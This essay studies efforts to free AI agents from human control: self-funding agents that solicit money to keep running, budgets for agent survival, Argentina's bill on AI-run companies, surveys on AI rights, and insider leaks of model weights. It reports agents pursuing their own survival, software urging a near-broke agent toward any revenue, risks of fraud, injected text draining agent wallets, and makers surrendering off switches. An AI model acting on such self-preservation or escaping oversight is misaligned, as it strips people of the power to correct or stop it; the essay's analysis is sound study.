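Other projects have had similar trouble. Build or die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that stopped, most of them presumably when their deposits ran out, and prints the last words of each. One that lasted 653 cycles wrote that it was "going to do so much more with that email list". The list marks some agents as "user killed", so their owners could still shut them down. According to *Day 58 the gap*, a log of another agent business, the agents could build and distribute products but after 58 days hadn't found one that people would pay for.

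By September 2026, agents were e-mailing journalists to ask for money. The agents were created by users of iLands, the company that hosts them. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, counted more than a dozen such e-mails to the magazine Futurism in six weeks. An agent called Yun, whose profile picture appeared to show a child, wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 and that its service had attracted no orders in 26 days. Looking for work was "a survival mechanic" for it, because every action used up its budget.

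Yun's e-mail resembles the pleas of the Spiral personas, but it includes a small price. Some people respond to such messages. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, wrote about a message from an agent that described itself as about 12 days old, in a post that drew over a million views. Conor Bronsdon, who writes a newsletter, contacted the agent and paid $8 for an essay, as he describes in Bronsdon (2026), *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*. He was interested in the agent's situation. The market for such essays would probably shrink if thousands of agents had the same story to sell, since Futurism could get an ordinary article from ChatGPT for nothing.

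### A budget for a self-funding agent

An agent with a fixed sum of money will last for

days = starting money ÷ (daily cost − daily income)

as long as its costs are higher than its income. If income at least equals cost, it can go on indefinitely. Qu and colleagues cite a cheap model, MiniMax M2.5, that costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or $24 a day without a break. For the server we can take the $5 that Conway mentions and assume that it covers a month, which adds about 17 cents a day. The total is $24.17.

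For weekly income, we can use $0 (Yun's 26 days), $8 (one essay at Bronsdon's price) or $200. The last figure also comes from Qu and colleagues, who cite a developer's LinkedIn post about an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned roughly $200 within one week.

| Starting money | No income | $8 a week | $200 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20 hours | 21 hours | keeps running |
| $600 | 25 days | 26 days | keeps running |
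| $50,000 | 5.7 years | 5.9 years | keeps running |

The right-hand column is optimistic. An income of $200 a week is $28.57 a day, which leaves a daily surplus of $4.40. If income fell by a sixth, the agent would lose money. The calculation also omits outside tools, transaction fees and failed attempts, and it assumes that a website will keep paying about ten cents each for blog posts without banning anyone who produces thousands of them.

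An agent can keep running much longer by working less. At one hour of model use a day, its daily costs drop to $1.17, and selling one $8 essay a week almost covers them by bringing in $1.14 a day. But that leaves the agent seven hours a week to find a customer and do the work.

An agent's survival is therefore weak evidence that it earns money. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* relays a single X thread about a Japanese project that gave six agents $600 each and no instructions. Five ran out of money. The sixth, Sami, was still running after five months, and had looked for paid programming tasks and sold books online. If the story is true, Sami may have supported itself. But $600 lasts 150 days at $4 a day, enough to run this cheap model for nearly four hours a day with no income. Only Sami's accounts could show whether it earned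 enough to support itself.

The bottom row matters most for what believers could do. Andreessen's gift would have kept a modest agent running for more than five years even if it earned nothing. The nearly $1,000 that James spent on the computer in his basement would have paid for about six weeks. Someone prepared to give $725 a month could support an agent for as long as they liked. Earning a steady income is the hardest problem for an agent on its own, and a patron removes it. A patron who gives an allowance keeps some control because they can stop paying, but they lose that control if they instead make a large gift to a wallet that only the agent can open.

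### What money doesn't solve

Qu and colleagues require a self-sovereign agent to act without human oversight, get and spend its own resources, survive the loss of any one host, and adapt when conditions change. An agent that covers its costs meets the second requirement but may still depend on a single host. TEE_HEE ran on one machine, and the Automatons run on Conway's machines. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of agents on blockchains, lists self-funding agents among the categories with the fewest entries.

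Qu and colleagues listed different obstacles in two versions of their paper. In March 2026 they read the available benchmarks as showing that agents could cover their costs on a range of tasks. They worried more about conditions outside tests, where websites demand proof of identity and ban automated accounts, and strangers can plant text that tricks an agent into sending them its money. In April they were more pessimistic about whether agents could do the work. They cited a test on realistic freelance projects in which agents succeeded only 2.5 per cent of the time, and pointed out that small early mistakes build up over a long job. An agent that tries to fix this by rewriting itself may lose abilities it already had.

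The 2.5 per cent figure dates from 2025, and agents have become much more capable since, so poor work is probably the obstacle shrinking fastest. Identity checks don't depend on the model's ability in the same way, but a human helper can pass them on the agent's behalf. Theft may become a bigger problem as agents become more independent. If a swindler empties a wallet that Ayrey manages, Ayrey can at least warn people and change the arrangements, but nobody could do that for an agent whose makers had permanently locked themselves out.

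An agent under financial pressure may also turn to crime. Qu and colleagues warn that one built for honest purposes could drift into spam or fraud if these paid better. Automaton's laws forbid both, but the same software includes instructions for an agent that is nearly out of money to seek any path to revenue. How well an agent follows the laws depends on its model's training, so a creator who chose a model with weaker ethical training would make the laws less effective even if their wording stayed the same.

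### Telling the motives apart

Observers disagree about why people make such agents. Qu and colleagues cite Truth Terminal as an agent that developers built to generate revenue. The BBC's article leaves open whether the agent is an art project, a scam, an influencer or a sentient being. The political scientist Kevin Munger, quoted in QOSHE's copy, thinks the project shows how such tools will soon be used "to convince people to send their owners money", though he doesn't accuse Ayrey of anything illegal. Hu and colleagues interviewed people in the field about their motives, but people with tokens or computing to sell have a reason to talk about autonomy whether or not they care about it.

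Giving up control of an agent can be a selling point. Phala calls agents in sealed hardware "unruggable", from the slang for developers who run off with investors' money. Traders want the maker to lose access to the agent's wallet so that the maker can't steal from it. A developer could therefore have entirely commercial reasons for giving up the keys, even though this is the act that looks most like liberating the agent.

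Dates help rule out some motives. Andreessen made his gift months before GOAT existed, so he can't have been trying to raise its price. He may have acted from conviction, amusement or a wish for attention, but $50,000 is too little money to a billionaire for us to infer which. The $TEE token appeared after TEE_HEE's announcement and apparently came from outside the team. Ayrey says other people gave him his 1.25 million GOAT, and that he hasn't traded since the price took off because he knows too much about how the bot works. Blockchains are public, so anyone can check this for the wallets known to be his, but not for any he might have kept secret.

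Publicity and art both need an audience, but someone who only wanted an agent to be free could release it quietly. Quiet releases are hard to count, so the known cases will always make publicity look more common than it is. What the makers do once people lose interest is a better sign of their motives. An artist may move on to another work and a promoter to another token, but a believer would keep paying for the server. Ayrey was still working on Truth Terminal in October 2025, more than a year after its first post, which suggests it was more than a stunt, although by then it was also worth a great deal of money.

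The makers also kept the kinds of control that people with a strong belief in AI freedom would be expected to give up. Ayrey approves the posts, TEE_HEE's makers could shut it down, and Conway runs the servers. They may still have been sincere. Ayrey told Agnew that Truth Terminal "reasons like a toddler", and Nous Research described it as a kid on training wheels, so they may think that AIs should be free when they are ready. People who sincerely believe this could say in advance what an agent must do to earn its independence, and name someone else to judge. Ayrey's promise to hand the wallet to a trust would be a test of this kind if the trustees could overrule him.

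Automaton could provide the clearest evidence, because its creators have to decide what to do when an agent runs out of money. Conway writes that an agent's death for lack of funds is "not a punishment" but physics, an odd attitude for anyone who sees the agent as a captive or a friend. A creator who wants a return would let a failing agent stop, so one who keeps funding an agent that has never earned anything, with no audience for it and no token to sell, is probably doing it for the agent's sake.

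## Laws that would let AI systems run companies and own property

Andy Ayrey manages Truth Terminal's wallet partly because a chatbot cannot legally own one. In early June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, seemed to offer a way round this when he wrote an article for the *Financial Times* proposing a new legal category of "non-human corporations" that AI agents or robots would operate.

### What legal personhood gives

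A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name. It can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Lawmakers can give something this status without believing it has a mind. Companies have had it for centuries, and New Zealand gave it to the Whanganui River in 2017, with human guardians to speak for the river.

An ordinary agent doesn't need legal personhood because its owner is a legal person. An agent without an owner may hold the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, but it doesn't legally own the money. It can't sue a thief who empties the wallet, and it has no enforceable contract with a hosting firm that takes its payment and deletes its files.

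Personhood would also make an agent easier to stop. A registered company has a public file, an address for court papers and usually a bank account that a judge can freeze. An anonymous agent that pays in cryptocurrency may have none of these. Someone who only wanted to put an agent beyond anyone's control might do better not to register it.

### Two kinds of company in the Argentine bill

Milei's government sent its bill to Congress on 29 May, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval. The bill would replace a companies law that dates from 1972, and most of its 277 articles have nothing to do with AI. Before the bill appeared, the business newspaper El Cronista explained that the existing law does not provide for a company without people behind it.

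*Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) offers two legal forms to someone who wants an AI to run a business. Under Article 14, a company of any type counts as an "automated company" if it works through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no staff for its ordinary operations. It must declare this in its statutes and put the word "Automatizada" in its name.

The second form is a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a company whose rules for making decisions and sharing profits can be written into software. The bill calls these rules the protocol. It allows a DAO to be wholly autonomous, but a DAO still needs people in two roles:

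- One or more legal representatives, who must be human, act for the DAO whenever something requires human intervention.
- A promoter signs the founding document and gets the DAO registered. The bill asks only for a "person", so a company might be able to do this.

Neither form makes the AI a legal person. The company owns the property and signs the contracts, and the AI is a tool it uses. The articles on these two forms don't recognise an AI as a possible shareholder, although *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the bill would let AI agents own a company. A DAO has to check the identity of anyone who acquires a share in it, and an AI has no legal identity to check.

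A DAO might, however, have no owner. An ordinary company's founding document must name its members, but a DAO's must name only the promoter and the representative. This may be what Milei had in mind when he wrote that human shareholders would be possible but not necessary. But the bill defines a company as one or more persons who agree to contribute to a business, and this rule applies to DAOs wherever it is compatible with their form. A court might have to decide whether a DAO without members is valid.

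The human representative would be a weak safeguard in such a company. The articles on DAOs give representatives no power to halt the protocol and no duty to supervise it. Representatives are liable for deliberate wrongdoing, abusing their powers, and breaking the law, the statutes or the instructions of the competent body. If software makes the DAO's decisions, a representative might be liable for refusing to carry out a lawful one.

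### Who would pay for the damage

Both kinds of company are liable for the harm their software does, but only with their own assets. A human is liable for the company's debts only while someone is setting it up, though Stanciuc's article describes the plan as keeping a human "on the hook for its debts". The promoter of a DAO has unlimited liability for the obligations of founding and registering it, but once it is registered, the DAO takes over these obligations and the promoter is released.

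Suppose an automated company has $10,000 and a 1 per cent chance each year of doing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10,000 a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is

0.01 × $10,000 = $100 a year

The people it harms would bear the other $9,900. Any small company with limited liability creates this problem, but human managers also worry about prison and their reputations. A legislature could require insurance or minimum capital, but the articles on automated companies and DAOs include neither requirement.

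If someone uses a company to break the law or to frustrate other people's rights, the bill lets courts hold liable the company's members or controllers, or anyone who in bad faith made the abuse possible. A fraudster who hid behind an AI company could therefore be held liable. But someone who founded a DAO without members, gave it money and sincerely expected it to behave well would be neither a member nor in bad faith, and might no longer control it.

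Such a founder would have lawfully come close to the fifth step on the scale of empowerment, giving up the means to stop an agent. One obstacle is that a DAO can be dissolved if access to its protocol is permanently lost through no fault of its members, which might apply if the founder threw away the only keys. But dissolving the company wouldn't switch off its software. The authorities would still have to find the servers, and they couldn't access a wallet whose key only the agent held.

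### Whose freedom Milei argues for

Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, write in Compact, an American magazine, that AI "will free us from the constraints of the human brain", just as the industrial revolution freed people from the limits of their muscles. The article's title, "Argentina Invites AI to Free Itself", sounds like a call to liberate AI, but the magazine may have chosen it, since newspapers usually write their own headlines. Milei also wants AI to "develop freely", by which he means without "premature and misguided regulation", according to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026). Such regulation would mainly bind the companies that build and use AI.

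The article also argues for shielding investors from a company's debts. Milei compares his plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, which he credits with introducing limited liability. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports that he cites *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a 2023 case in which an American court found that a DAO could count as a general partnership. Partners in a general partnership are personally liable for its debts, so the ruling put human investors at risk.

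Anyone who wanted to free AI systems themselves would presumably object to people switching them off, selling them or altering them against their will. The provisions on AI companies don't protect AI systems from any of this. If an automated company has shareholders, they can vote to dissolve it, and the AI that runs it has no say. Milei's article therefore makes the same case as most of effective accelerationism, that people should be free to build and use AI, and has little in common with calls to free the AI itself.

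Libertarian economics and competition for investment both help to explain the plan. The bill as a whole looks libertarian, since most of its rules apply only where a company's members haven't agreed otherwise, and public registries may not add conditions. These freedoms go well beyond what an AI company would need. Tomás Borovinsky, a professor at the National University of San Martín, sees the article in *Compact* as part of an attempt to make Argentina a "frontier society" that tests new institutions before other countries adopt them.

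The sections on AI look more like an attempt to attract business. Milei told technology firms that Argentina was "open for business" and promised them the most attractive legal and fiscal environment. When Sturzenegger presented the bill to senators in June, he told them that the reform was a chance to attract innovative companies. The lower house approved tax and customs incentives for investments of more than $1 billion that same day, as Convergencialatina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026) reports. Neither Milei nor Sturzenegger is known to have argued that AI systems deserve rights or should succeed humanity.

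### Harari's objections and the debate in the Senate

The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned at Davos in January that governments might one day grant AI legal personality. In *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende* (2026), he writes that he never imagined it would happen only four months later. He points out that an AI company could hire people, take them to court and donate to political campaigns without any human making the decision. It would be good at exploiting legal loopholes and hard to keep from breaking the law. Perfil's *Yuval Noah Harari advirtió que Milei "creará un 'Estado IA' incontrolable"* (2026) reports his fear that political and financial systems would have no tools left to control such companies.

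Harari's strongest point is that software could pursue thousands of lawsuits, loopholes and donations at once, whereas a company with human managers can pursue only as many as its staff have time for. It is less clear that the authorities would lose all their tools, because the bill lets courts dissolve a company whose main business is crime and requires a DAO to help identify the people who ultimately benefit from it. These powers are much less useful against a DAO with no beneficiaries. Officials would also need a court order to inspect any part of its protocol that counts as a trade secret.

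Milei defended the plan again in June and got into a public dispute with Harari (Gestión, *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica*, 2026). At a hearing on 24 June, senators raised concerns including liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, 2026). Sturzenegger answered that there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the national companies inspectorate, added that the reform would not change civil or criminal liability (Senado de la Nación, *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*).

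Sturzenegger may be right that an AI would make no more mistakes than a human manager, but that doesn't settle who is liable for the mistakes it does make. Ramírez's assurance doesn't fully settle this either, because criminal law works mainly by punishing people, and an automated company may have nobody who made the decision.

Much of the opposition to the bill has little to do with AI. By August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, was clashing with the company lawyer Ricardo Nissen over the bill, and Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen por el proyecto* (2026) lists the automated company among its most criticised features. But several experts who spoke in committee that month objected that the bill would take powers over company registers away from the provinces. A provincial senate made the same complaint in Senado de Corrientes' *Resolución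 Nº 14*, which lists six articles, none of them about AI. A separate lower-house bill, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and DAOs but puts "human responsibility" in its title, so some of Argentina's legislators seem willing to accept AI-run companies on stricter terms.

The government's bill was still in a Senate committee on 19 August, when La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reported that the chair had called another meeting for the following week. No vote on it seems to have taken place since. If Congress passes the bill, it will take effect 180 days after publication, and nobody could register one of these companies before then.

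### The Truth Collective

The Truth Collective was set up in 2025 to hold Truth Terminal's assets until AIs can own property themselves. The Argentine bill wouldn't meet that condition. Ayrey could move the wallet into an automated company, but the company would own it, and whoever owned the company could sell the chatbot along with its other assets.

Until the law changes, the chatbot has to rely on the goodwill of the people in charge, because it couldn't take them to court if they spent the money on themselves. Many American states have dealt with a similar problem for pets by letting people leave money for an animal's care and allowing a court to appoint someone to enforce the arrangement. The Truth Collective could likewise name an outsider with the power to sue it.

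A law that let AIs own property would also have to deal with copying, because anyone with access to a model's file can duplicate it. If two copies of Truth Terminal were running, each with its own memories, somebody would have to decide which one owned the wallet. Companies avoid this problem because each has a single entry in a register. Legislators might therefore find it easier to give property rights to a registered body that acts for an AI than to the AI itself.

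Of these efforts, the Truth Collective comes closest to expressing a belief in AI's worth, because it treats a chatbot as a future owner rather than a way to make money for shareholders. It doesn't require a firm belief, though. Someone as wary as Ayrey of saying such systems have souls could still want to keep the money safe in case the chatbot turns out to have a claim to it.

### American states that deny AI personhood

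Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, in a law that also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. The other items on that list suggest that legislators were at least as worried about campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals as about AI. Utah passed a similar law in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, targets AI specifically. It would declare AI systems non-sentient, forbid them to own property or manage companies, and make people responsible for the harm the systems cause.

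Idaho's law would probably not keep out an automated company from Argentina, because Idaho already treats a company as a legal person, even if software runs it. Ohio's bill would go further because it also covers who may manage a company.

These measures block the third step on the scale of empowerment, a change in the law in AI's favour, but they don't prevent the later ones. Someone in Idaho can still give an agent the only key to a wallet, although the agent won't legally own what is inside. Denying AI personhood also doesn't settle whether AI systems matter morally, even if some believers think it does. Animals aren't legal persons in Idaho either, but the state still punishes cruelty to them.

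## How many people hold these convictions and why few act on them

Nobody has counted the people who want AI agents to be free, but researchers have surveyed related opinions. The results depend heavily on the question. About three in ten American adults agree that an AI with experiences of its own should be free from people's control, but only about one in forty thinks AI is developing too slowly.

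### Surveys about conscious AI

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In the question closest to this subject, they asked respondents to suppose they were confident that an AI could perceive and feel, and then to say whether it should have the autonomy to "act freely and not be under the control of others". Of the 340 members of the public who answered, 33 per cent agreed, as did 29 per cent of the 232 researchers. Only 13 per cent of the public respondents and 9 per cent of the researchers agreed strongly, and more than half of each group disagreed.

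These views depend on supposing that an AI is conscious. The median researcher put the chance that any AI already had conscious experience at 1 per cent, and the median member of the public at 5 per cent. For 2034 the medians rose to 25 and 30 per cent. Someone can therefore favour freedom for a conscious AI but see no reason to free any existing system. About three quarters of each group also wanted a conscious AI to be accountable for its actions, which would be hard to arrange for an agent that nobody could stop.

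Almost half of the public (48 per cent) also thought the AI system's own opinion would be very or extremely important in deciding whether it had experience, compared with 34 per cent of researchers. Many people would thus give weight to statements that even a chatbot without wishes makes, which helps explain why chatbots' pleas affect people.

Only 6.2 per cent of the invited researchers took part. The invitation left out the exact topic, so people with strong views on AI consciousness had no special reason to accept. But the researchers were invited because they had published in leading conferences and journals, and Dreksler and colleagues call for a separate study of those who build the most advanced systems. They also warn that respondents' answers may not match how they would act.

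The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to animals and AI, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of Americans since 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2021 and 2023 rounds and reports that 37.7 per cent backed legal rights for sentient AI, and 35.6 per cent would consider joining a demonstration for it. In the 2024 round, 17 per cent of 1,099 adults thought sentient AIs already existed, 45 per cent thought they didn't and the rest weren't sure (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*).

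In the same round, 66 per cent of those with an opinion wanted a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58 per cent in 2021. A person can consistently want both rights for sentient AI and a ban on developing it, because someone who believes we would owe a conscious being its freedom may think it wiser not to make one. Concern for AI's welfare is therefore a poor measure of successionism, whose supporters want such beings to exist.

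All these percentages could change with a different sample. Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits volunteers for research. Only 11 per cent thought sentient AIs existed, and 57 per cent wanted the ban. Differences in age, politics and experience with AI explained little of the gap between the samples on most measures. Dreksler and colleagues also recruited their public sample through Prolific, whose users showed less moral concern for AI, so the 33 per cent who favoured autonomy may understate national support.

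*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) reports that an earlier Sentience Institute survey on factory farming failed to replicate, which is another reason for caution. It also describes an experiment in which about one in six opponents of legal personhood for AI changed their minds after researchers told them that companies, and in some countries parts of nature, already have it. People who change their minds so easily probably hadn't thought much about the question, and few would risk prison over it.

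### Surveys about speed and replacement

Few Americans are enthusiastic about AI. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 9 per cent of adults were more excited than concerned about it and 52 per cent were more concerned than excited. In November 2021, when the question was worded slightly differently, 18 per cent were more excited. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found that just under one in ten Americans wanted companies to develop expert-level AI through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

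Neither figure measures support for effective accelerationism, because both include people who simply like technology or distrust regulation. The 2.5 per cent of respondents who told Anthis and colleagues that AI development was too slow are a slightly better measure. That would be 6.5 million of the roughly 260 million American adults, but many of them may only want better medicines sooner.

None of these surveys included a question about whether AI should replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 classification of expert opinion by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, doesn't measure support for that view either, because it groups experts only by what they predict. Some expect the first country or company with superintelligence to dominate the rest, some expect humanity to lose control and probably die out, and some expect AI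 to take over much human work without transforming civilisation. A successionist who expected human extinction and welcomed it would belong in the same group as someone working to prevent it.

The only figures for AI devotion are unchecked ones from its leaders and observers. For example, Levandowski counted a couple of thousand people in 2023, and Lopez estimated that there were about 10,000 cases of Spiral personas.

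### Believers inside AI companies

Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist who told the *Wall Street Journal* that some researchers regard loyalty to humans as a mental contagion, also said that these researchers are few but "positioned in stations of great influence". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* repeats the remark and points out that Richard Sutton, the most eminent of them, doesn't run a big technology firm or design its models.

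The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews researchers at leading AI companies off the record, gave a similar account to the podcaster Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026. At a conference workshop, a man told Sun that he worried less about humanity's fate than about the possibility that "the monkeys" (humans) "are still running the show". Another influential person said he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. Sun calls such views "successionist-lite" because some of these people are indifferent to human control rather than actively opposed to it. She doesn't think most people at the companies share these views.

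Andrew Critch, the AI researcher who helped write the fictional future about robot rights, estimated from memory on social media that more than 5 per cent of the AI professionals he had talked to about human extinction argued that it would be morally acceptable. He recalled that about another 5 per cent thought it would be good.

These estimates are weak because they depend on whom the observer happened to meet, and someone known to be interested in human extinction will hear more about it than others. Lanier gave no number, so "small" could mean fifty people or five thousand. Several of the accounts may describe the same circle in San Francisco, including guests at Faggella's symposia. The estimates could also be too low, because employees who fear for their reputation may keep quiet about such views.

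Observers can also mistake hesitation for belief. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Peter Thiel struggled to say whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Many people have since treated his hesitation as an admission that he would not, but someone who hopes that humans will change themselves into something better might also hesitate.

According to an unverified story, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed an employee in 2025 for posts about the replacement of humanity. *Worker at xAI fired for tweet about human extinction*, a discussion on a software vendor's forum, names no employee, gives no date and doesn't quote the post. One contributor admits to not having seen the post, and others use the story to recommend the vendor's product. A different dismissal is better documented, in a lawsuit reported in Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*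 (2026). The engineer Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 for complaining that it neglected the safety of its chatbot. If that is true, he wanted more control over AI, which is the opposite of what the forum story describes.

### What an insider can do

Unlike a customer, an employee may already have permission to use a model's weight files. The two best-known leaks of weights both involved people with authorised access. In February 2023 Meta began sending its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer that had received the model early. Nobody is known to have leaked either model because they believed AI should be free, but the cases show how little effort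 a leak can take once someone has the file.

Most employees of an AI company can't leak a model's weights. Salespeople and lawyers don't need access to them, and many researchers can send requests to a model but can't copy it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, recommended that companies keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and give fewer people access. A company that follows this advice could employ many successionists without giving any of them the chance to leak a model.

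Experience with government secrets suggests that such leaks are rare but that one can be enough. About five million Americans held security clearances in 2013, when Edward Snowden gave journalists a huge collection of intelligence documents. In that decade, only a handful of people with clearances did anything comparable for reasons of conscience. As a systems administrator, Snowden could reach far more files than most cleared staff, so his leak depended on his access as much as his motive.

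An insider also has lawful influence. Sun argues that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs affect decisions for everyone. A researcher who is indifferent to human control might argue against a safeguard, or train an agent to care about its own survival, without breaking any rule. This belongs to the second step on the scale of empowerment, building more capable AI, but it could have larger consequences than the theft of an old model. It is also much harder to detect, because a colleague who only wanted a faster product might make the same choice.

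### The gap between opinion and action

Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, psychologists who study political violence, describe opinion and action as two separate pyramids. They think it is a mistake to imagine a single staircase from moderate belief to extreme action. At the base of the opinion pyramid are people who don't care about a cause. Above them are sympathisers, then people who think violence for the cause is justified, and at the top a few who feel a personal moral duty to take part. At the base of the action pyramid are people who do nothing. Above them are people who campaign legally, then those who break the law, and at the top terrorists, who attack civilians.

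A person can be high on one pyramid and low on the other. Someone may feel a duty to fight but stay at home. Someone else may join an attack for a brother's sake, or for excitement, with little interest in the cause. Sutton sympathises with succession and acts legally, by giving talks. James, who tried to move ChatGPT into his basement, went from curiosity to a sense of duty within weeks and had never campaigned for AI. A third of respondents told Dreksler and colleagues that a conscious AI should be free. These respondents are at most sympathisers, and only with conscious AI, which few of them think exists yet.

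In other causes, few people who hold an extreme opinion act illegally on it. In November 2006 Eliza Manningham-Buller, then head of the British security service MI5, cited polls suggesting that over 100,000 people in Britain thought the London bombings of July 2005 were justified. Her officers and the police knew of about 1,600 people who were plotting or supporting terrorism. The second figure is about 1.6 per cent of the first, although some plotters must have escaped notice and some of those under investigation may have been innocent.

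Animal liberation is a closer comparison, because its activists also break into buildings to rescue beings they regard as captives. In 2005 the FBI told the US Senate that animal-rights and environmental extremists had claimed responsibility for over 1,200 criminal acts between January 1990 and June 2004. If each act involved three people and nobody took part twice, there would have been about 3,600 offenders. That estimate is certainly too high, since some groups carried out a series of arsons. In a 2003 Gallup poll, a quarter of Americans, or about 54 million adults, thought animals deserved the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation. Even with 3,600 offenders, only about one in 15,000 of those adults would have broken the law. Among the roughly 750,000 members and supporters that PETA claimed at the time, the rate would be about one in 200.

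These two rates differ almost entirely because of who is counted as a sympathiser. The same problem will arise with AI, where action will look extremely rare if we count everyone who answers yes to a survey question and much more common if we count only people who have joined something.

People may also believe that something is extremely important and still pay it little attention. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. While 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity to extinction, only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. Those who thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two made up 25 per cent of voters, or more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. If fear for their own lives has so little effect on people's priorities,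 concern for a machine's welfare probably has even less.

### The wish to matter

Arie Kruglanski, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, and his colleagues think people turn to extremism when they badly want to matter. A humiliation, a failure or a chance to become a hero may bring on this need. The person also needs a story in which a particular act would earn respect, and a group of people who approve of it.

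In 2017, Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski published a study of nearly 1,500 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States. Those who had suffered failures at work or in relationships, or who had radical friends or relatives, were more likely to have used violence. Everyone in the data had committed a crime, so we can't learn from it how many people had the same experiences and committed none.

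The theory fits Jonathan Gavalas fairly well. His marriage was ending when, according to his father's lawsuit, Gemini gave him a heroic mission. It fits James less well because he has described no comparable loss, but he too came to think he had a momentous task. Neither man belonged to a group. If the accounts are accurate, their chatbots supplied both the story and the approval that a recruit would normally get from other people. A lonely believer could once have changed his mind for lack of encouragement, but a chatbot that agrees with its users may keep him convinced.

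Successionists and accelerationists can feel important without breaking the law. They start companies, speak to applauding audiences and argue with famous opponents. Kruglanski's theory therefore predicts few criminals among them, at least while they have such opportunities. But the theory is easy to fit to a case afterwards, because almost everyone has failed at something and wants to matter.

Both theories come from research on political violence, but freeing an agent needn't be violent. People may find it easier to copy a file or throw away a key than to hurt someone. If so, the rates of action found for terrorism and arson could be too low for AI, even if the theories are right about the psychology.

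### Why believers hold back

A believer who wants AI to advance can take a well-paid job in the industry, invest in it or write in its favour. Working at a leading company would probably do more for a successionist's aims than freeing one agent could. Almost all known acts by successionists and accelerationists have been lawful ones like these, and Andreessen's gift to Truth Terminal was also legal.

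These outlets are much less useful to someone who thinks a particular AI is suffering now, because buying shares in OpenAI does nothing for a captive persona. Such people can still publish and campaign, as most Spiral users did, and Blake Lemoine is not known to have gone further. But James and Gavalas could have campaigned too, and animal activists still break into laboratories despite the many lawful animal charities. Lawful outlets seem to reduce illegal action but not eliminate it.

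Believing that AI's triumph is inevitable should also remove the urgency to act, as it seems to for the followers of Theta Noir. This explains inaction less well in general, because many Marxists thought the revolution was inevitable and still went to prison for trying to bring it about sooner, and accelerationists care about speed above all. The rescue attempts offer some support for the explanation, since James, at least, thought his chatbot was in danger. But people who believe that AI will triumph in the end could also come to think that one particular system is in danger.

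Stealing a leading model is difficult, which explains why nobody outside a company is known to have done it to free the model. But the difficulty deters only people who understand it. James, for example, spent nearly $1,000 on a plan that couldn't work. Difficulty also doesn't explain why believers haven't released open-weight agents, since that takes only moderate skill. The makers of TEE_HEE had far more skill than that and still kept their off switch.

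Most people who hold these convictions don't seem to want today's agents to be free, which may be why few act on them. Successionists who follow Faggella are waiting for a worthy system, and accelerationists mostly want freedom for developers. The surveys fit this explanation, since most people who would free a conscious AI doubt that one exists.

Believers in AI also have little to be angry about. Companies are building more capable systems every few months, and Verdon thinks his side has won for now. The people who have turned to violence over AI are its opponents. Qureshi, introducing the interview, mentions a Molotov cocktail thrown at the house of OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, and shots fired at the home of a politician who had supported a data centre. Sun thinks such attacks become more likely when people feel they have no other way to influence what happens. Employees and investors in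 the AI industry have plenty of influence, but a lonely user who loves a chatbot has almost none.

### A rough estimate

We can combine these figures in a simple formula:

expected acts = holders × share who favour release × share who act × share with access

The table applies it to two acts over about ten years: stealing a leading model's weights to free the model, and releasing an agent built on an open-weight model.

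| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| People who hold one of the convictions | 10,000 | 6.5 million |
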